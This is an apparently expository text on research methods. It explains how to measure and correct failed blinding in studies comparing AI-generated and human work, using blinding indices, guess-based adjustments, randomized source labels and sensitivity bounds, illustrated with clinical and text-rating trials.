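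In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists read 3,495 heart scans. For each scan, either an AI system or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had first estimated what share of its blood the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat. The cardiologists corrected the estimate where necessary and then guessed who had made it.

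| True source | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Sonographer | 573 | 418 | 764 | 1,755 |

The index is (557 − 427) ÷ 1,740, or 0.07, for the AI group and (573 − 418) ÷ 1,755, or 0.09, for the sonographer group. The article's main text swaps these two values. By a common rule of thumb, an index between −0.2 and 0.2 indicates good blinding. The index is low partly because many of the answers were "uncertain". When the cardiologists did guess, they were right 57% of the time.

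The bias can be calculated from the index. If raters recognise both sources equally well, each group's index equals *g* × (2*p* − 1), so multiplying it by *b*, the points that depend on a guess, gives the bias. If they don't, the average of the two indices can be used instead, provided that unsure raters' scores fall halfway between those of raters who guess human and those of raters who guess AI. In the radiation oncology study, where nobody was recorded as unsure, the index was 0.44 for the model's answers and 0.56 for the specialists'. The average is 0.5, so the bias was half of *b*, as calculated earlier.

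The formula also shows why the 0.2 cut-off is arbitrary. If a guess moves a score by one point, an average index of 0.2 produces a bias of 0.2 points. That bias is harmless when the human and model scores are two points apart, but could reverse the result when they are 0.1 points apart.

One group's blinding index can mislead without the other's. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which nearly all patients in both groups thought they had real acupuncture. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed so, giving an index of 1, which alone would look like a complete failure of blinding. Of the 21 who had sham acupuncture, 19 guessed the same, giving an index of −0.81. The average of the two indices is about 0.10. A panel that guessed "AI" for nearly every response would produce the same pattern.

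Petroff and colleagues therefore prefer a single figure, the share of treated patients who think they had the treatment minus the share of untreated patients who think they did. For the acupuncture trial, this is 100% − 90%, or about 0.10 again. With "AI" in place of the treatment, their index is *m* − *h*. It can still be 0 when guesses from raters with opposite beliefs about AI cancel out, so researchers should look at each rater's guesses as well as the total.

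### A reported check on three models

In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) checked whether their blinding worked. Three orthodontists scored answers that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to patients' questions in English and Turkish. After scoring, each orthodontist saw 30 of the answers again and named the model or said "unsure". They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Ozcan and Allaf conclude that the raters could not reliably identify the model from its answers and that the blinding worked.

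The check is too small to support that conclusion firmly. Even if all 90 guesses count, the combined rate is about 42%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 32% to 53%. The orthodontists may have been guessing blindly, or they may have recognised the model half the time. The sample may also be smaller than 90. No whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 42% or 38%, so the percentages may leave out the "unsure" answers.

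The answers were probably easier to tell apart than the guesses suggest. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as many as Claude's 265 and GPT-4o's 288. Someone who knew this could have attributed the long answers to Gemini and guessed at random between Claude and GPT-4o for the rest. If the lengths rarely overlapped, that person would have been right on about two-thirds of the English answers. The orthodontists may not have known that Gemini's answers tended to be longer.

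Raters could also have noticed that many long answers seemed to come from one source, and formed an opinion of it without knowing its name. Researchers could detect this by showing raters two answers and asking whether the same model wrote both, since a question about the model's name would not reveal it.

### Adjusting the results for correct guesses

When raters guess better than chance, a researcher may want to know what the result would have been otherwise. Szigeti and colleagues devised a method for this in their 2023 paper on drug trials. It works in four steps, given here for human and model texts:

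1. Sort the scores into four groups: model texts taken for AI, model texts taken for human, human texts taken for human, and human texts taken for AI.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the spread of scores in each group.
3. Draw random scores from these curves to build an artificial dataset in which half the guesses are right. The two correct-guess groups keep their original sizes relative to each other, and so do the two wrong-guess groups.
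4. Compare the human and model scores in the artificial data. Repeat the draw 100 times and average the results.

Szigeti and colleagues tested the method on simulated drug trials with 230 patients each. Side effects let 70% of the patients guess their treatment correctly. The researchers varied whether the drug had a real effect and whether patients who believed they were taking it got a boost. They simulated 500 trials for each combination.

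| Drug works | Belief raises scores | Trials finding an effect, unadjusted | Trials finding an effect, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | 6% |
| Yes | No | 86% | 84% |
| No | Yes | 78% | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | 99% | 82% |

In the third row, the drug did nothing, yet 78% of the ordinary analyses found an effect. The adjustment cut these false positives to 3%. In the last row, the drug's true effect was 3 points. The ordinary analysis put it at 5.69 on average, and the adjusted estimate was 3.04.

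The researchers then applied the method to their own trial of microdosing (taking very small amounts of a psychedelic). Participants had guessed correctly 72% of the time. Before the adjustment, microdosing seemed to improve five self-rated outcomes, including mood and creativity. Afterwards, only the effect on energy remained significant, and it was about 40% smaller.

### How the adjustment can erase a real difference

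In all these simulations, patients guessed their treatment from side effects, never from how well they were doing. Raters of texts, however, often judge the quality first and guess the source from it.

Suppose a study has 100 model texts, 80 of them good, and 100 human texts, 20 of them good. Good texts score 5 and the others score 3. Raters ignore the source when they score, but they guess "AI" exactly when a text is good.

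| True source | Taken for AI (score 5) | Taken for human (score 3) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 | 20 | 4.6 |
| Human | 20 | 80 | 3.4 |

The model's texts really are better by 1.2 points. The raters guess the source correctly 80% of the time, so the adjustment reduces the correct guesses from 160 to 100 and raises the wrong ones from 40 to 100. The artificial data then contain 50 model texts that score 5 and 50 that score 3, and the same numbers of human texts. Both sources now average 4, so the adjustment has removed the real gap.

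The same table of scores and guesses would also result if all the texts deserved a 3, raters guessed the source from long dashes, and they added two points to anything they thought was AI. In that case, the true gap would be zero and the adjustment would be right. We can't tell from the table which explanation is true, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help.

Reporting the results with and without adjustment doesn't guarantee that the true gap lies between them. Suppose the raters in the first story take a point off any text they think is AI. Good texts now score 4, so the model's average falls to 3.8 and the human average to 3.2. The observed gap is 0.6 and the adjusted gap is still zero, but the true gap is 1.2.

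Szigeti and colleagues warn that the adjustment can hide a real benefit if patients guess correctly because they feel better, so researchers should first find out what the guesses were based on. In the microdosing trial, 55% of participants said they relied mainly on bodily or perceptual sensations and 23% on mental benefits, which supports using the adjustment there. Raters of texts often cannot separate the two kinds of clue, and Sackett's objection to end-of-trial guesses applies to any correction based on them.

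The same problem affects simpler analyses that split the results by guess. He et al. found that cardiologists changed the AI's estimates by an average of 0.97 percentage points less than the sonographers'. The difference was 1.72 points when the cardiologists were unsure of the source, but only 0.18 when they thought it was AI. The cardiologists guessed after making their corrections, so the need for a large correction may have prompted some guesses. The smaller difference therefore doesn't show that suspecting AI wiped out its advantage.

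### Designs that need no concealment

Researchers can choose a design that doesn't rely on blinding instead of repairing a failed blind. These designs answer different questions, so the choice depends on the claim being tested.

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels assigned at random | Which texts do people rate higher when both sources carry the same mix of labels? | Readers may not believe the labels |
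| Equal unblinding | Which option does better when people know what they are getting in both cases? | People may expect more from one option |
| Outcomes that don't depend on opinion | Which work is correct, or achieves its purpose? | Some qualities can't be checked |
| Bounds on the bias | Could raters' beliefs explain the result? | The answer depends on an assumed limit |

### Labels assigned at random

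Label experiments can remove bias from a comparison as well as measure prejudice. If researchers randomly put human and AI labels on texts from both sources, and readers believe the labels, then readers think that half the model texts and half the human texts are AI. This makes *m* equal to *h*, so the bias disappears from the comparison even if readers are strongly prejudiced. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, for example, GPT-4's relationship advice averaged 4.05 and human advice 3.46 over both labels. As far as readers believed the labels, that difference reflects the texts and not beliefs about their source.

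With more than two sources, a text can be mislabeled in several ways. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) compares financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert and an online community. Some participants see correct labels, some see none, and some see wrong ones. For this last group, the researchers switch the wrong labels between two tasks, so that AI-style advice is labeled once as an expert's and once as the community's. This keeps the result from depending on a single way of mislabeling the advice.

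The design breaks down when readers don't believe the labels. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave beginning programmers feedback written by Claude Sonnet 4 on their code. They told 50 of them that it came from a human teaching assistant, and 23 (46%) did not believe it. Those 23 then wrote simpler code, by 0.77 standard deviations, than people who had been told their feedback came from an AI. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who doubt a label may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a label people reject can be worse than no label.

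Removing the doubters can bias the comparison. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a Covid conspiracy theory with a chatbot labelled as either a human or an AI. Belief in the theory fell by 5.88 percentage points more under the human label. The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, but equally suspicious people stayed in the AI group because they had no false label to doubt. Suspicious people may also be harder to talk out of a conspiracy theory, so removing them only from the human-label group could make that label look more effective. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, which is reassuring, but the researchers did not measure how suspicious they were by nature.

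It is safer to keep participants in their assigned groups and report how many believed the label. Researchers have to ask about belief directly. Festor and colleagues excluded people who could not recall their label, but a person can remember a label and still think it is false. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an earlier experiment that asked readers how much they doubted the label. The more they suspected that AI had edited a reply labeled as human, the less empathetic they found it.

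Doubt about the labels matters most when it depends on the true source. Suppose half the texts from each source are labeled AI and half human. Readers accept every AI label, but they reject the human label on 40% of the model texts and 10% of the human texts that carry it. They then take 70% of all model texts for AI (the 50% labeled AI, plus 40% of the rest) and 55% of all human texts (50%, plus 10% of the rest). The difference, *m* − *h*, is 0.15, where it would be 0 if doubt didn't depend on the source. That is still much better than the 0.5 in the radiation oncology study.

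Researchers can make labels more believable by choosing texts that could plausibly come from either source. Festor and colleagues used the 50 human and 50 GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had rated most human-sounding. The human texts still scored higher on that rating, at 4.87 out of 5 against 4.40 for GPT-4's. This selection also narrows the conclusion, since people who ask GPT-4 for advice don't normally get only its most human-sounding replies.

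### Comparison under equal unblinding

If concealment is impossible, researchers can make it fail equally on both sides. Trials of psychedelic therapy need this because patients nearly always know whether they took the drug. According to the University of California, San Francisco, where Szigeti works, placebo patients in these trials improve less than those in trials of ordinary antidepressants, partly because they realise what they got. In the antidepressant trials, more placebo patients think they may be on the real drug. A psychedelic's advantage over placebo therefore looks larger than an antidepressant's, even if the two drugs work equally well.

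Williams, Barnett and Szigeti (2026), in *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression*, avoided this problem by ignoring the placebo groups. They compared patients' improvement in 8 psychedelic trials with improvement in 16 open antidepressant trials, in which patients knew what they were taking. Patients in both sets of trials improved by about 12 points on a standard depression scale. The antidepressants did better by 0.3 points, a difference well within chance. Knowing the treatment did seem to help patients on antidepressants, who improved by 1.3 points more in open trials than in blinded ones.

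*Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cautions that this is not a head-to-head test, because the patients and the intensity of treatment differed between trials. Even if both groups know which treatment they are getting, someone who volunteers for psychedelic therapy may expect more of it than a patient expects of another antidepressant.

The same difficulty limits equal unblinding in comparisons of human and model work. Raters who know both sources may like one better, so the result shows which text people prefer when they know who wrote it. That is useful to know for a service that will have to disclose its use of AI, but it isn't a fair test of the writing.

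When raters recognise two models equally often, a shared human baseline is more reliable for comparing the models with each other than with people. Suppose model A beats the human answers by 0.5 points and model B beats them by 0.2. If raters also treat suspected AI work the same way in both comparisons, both leads contain the same bias. Subtracting one lead from the other removes that bias, so A is better than B by 0.3 points, even though neither lead over people is reliable.

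### Outcomes that don't depend on opinion

Some work, such as arithmetic or code with tests, can be checked without asking anyone how good it is. The trial by He and colleagues had a partial check of this kind, because a cardiologist had already read every scan in ordinary practice before the trial. The final readings in the trial differed from those earlier ones by an average of 6.29 percentage points when the AI had made the first estimate, and 7.23 when a sonographer had. The check was only partial because participants' opinions of AI could still have affected the final readings, though not the earlier ones.

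An objective measurement can still be biased by the source of a text if a person has to act on the text first. Morris and Maes used a program to score the complexity of learners' code, so no rater was involved. Yet people who believed a human was giving the feedback spent more time on the task than people who got AI feedback after the same delay. A study that measures how much students learn from human and AI explanations could have the same problem, since students may try harder for a human teacher. A study that tests a model's code by running it would avoid this problem because no person has to act on the code first.

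The larger limit is that many important qualities have no such test. A program can check whether a condolence letter gets the dead person's name right, but not whether it comforts the family.

### Bounds for the largest plausible bias

After a study's blind has failed, researchers can still ask how large the bias could be, but without assumptions the data can't usefully limit the answer. In *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials*, Amador, Hudgens and Schwartz (2026) worked out what can be inferred about an unblinded trial from a blinded one, and vice versa. In one of their examples, a dental trial, tooth decay stopped in 56% of children who got a new treatment and 46% of those who got the standard one. The children did not know which treatment they had, so the blinded effect is 10 percentage points. If they had known, each rate could in principle have been anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect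 could lie anywhere between −100 and 100 points.

Conversely, an unblinded study places no limit on what a blinded one would have found. The same is true of a comparison in which raters recognise the source of every text. Researchers can narrow the range of possible results only by making assumptions, and Amador and colleagues suggest that recorded beliefs about the treatment might help.

For ratings, the natural assumption is a limit on how far a belief about the source can move a score. If no rater's score moves by more than *B* points, then

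observed gap − *B* ≤ true gap ≤ observed gap + *B*

This holds however well raters guess. If the raters all have similar attitudes to AI, the researcher can narrow the range by replacing *B* with *B* × (*m* − *h*). A panel with opposing attitudes needs the wider range, because its guesses can balance out and still bias the scores.

A label experiment with similar texts and raters can suggest a value for *B*. Festor and colleagues found an average label effect of 0.31 points, and the top of their margin of error is about 0.5. Suppose a model leads by 0.59 points in a blinded study of relationship advice, the same lead GPT-4 had in their experiment. Its true lead is then at least 0.28 points if *B* is 0.31, or at least 0.09 if *B* is the more cautious 0.5. Both calculations use an average effect as the maximum for any rater and leave out chance error in the measured lead.

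It may be easier to calculate how strong the bias would have to be to explain the whole result. For raters with similar attitudes, the required bias is the observed gap divided by *m* − *h*, where *m* and *h* are the shares of the model's and the humans' replies that raters took for AI. In the therapy study, the model led by 0.23 points on empathy, and raters took 63% of its replies and 21% of the psychologists' for AI. To create that lead, raters would have had to add about 0.55 points (0.23 / 0.42) to replies they thought were AI. Most label experiments have found a penalty for AI, so the failed blind probably didn't create the lead.

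VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, provide a similar rule for yes-or-no judgements:

true ratio ≥ observed ratio ÷ largest plausible bias

Bias here means how many times as likely raters are to say "yes" to one source as to the other when the truth is the same. In the radiation oncology study, raters thought that 16% of the model's answers and 13% of the specialists' might harm a patient, a ratio of 1.23. If bias made raters at most 1.1 times as likely to suspect harm in the model's answers, the true ratio would be at least 1.12. If it made them 1.23 times as likely, the model's answers could have been no more dangerous than the specialists'. A bias that small is plausible because raters recognised 72% of the model's answers, so the harm ratings are weak evidence against the model.
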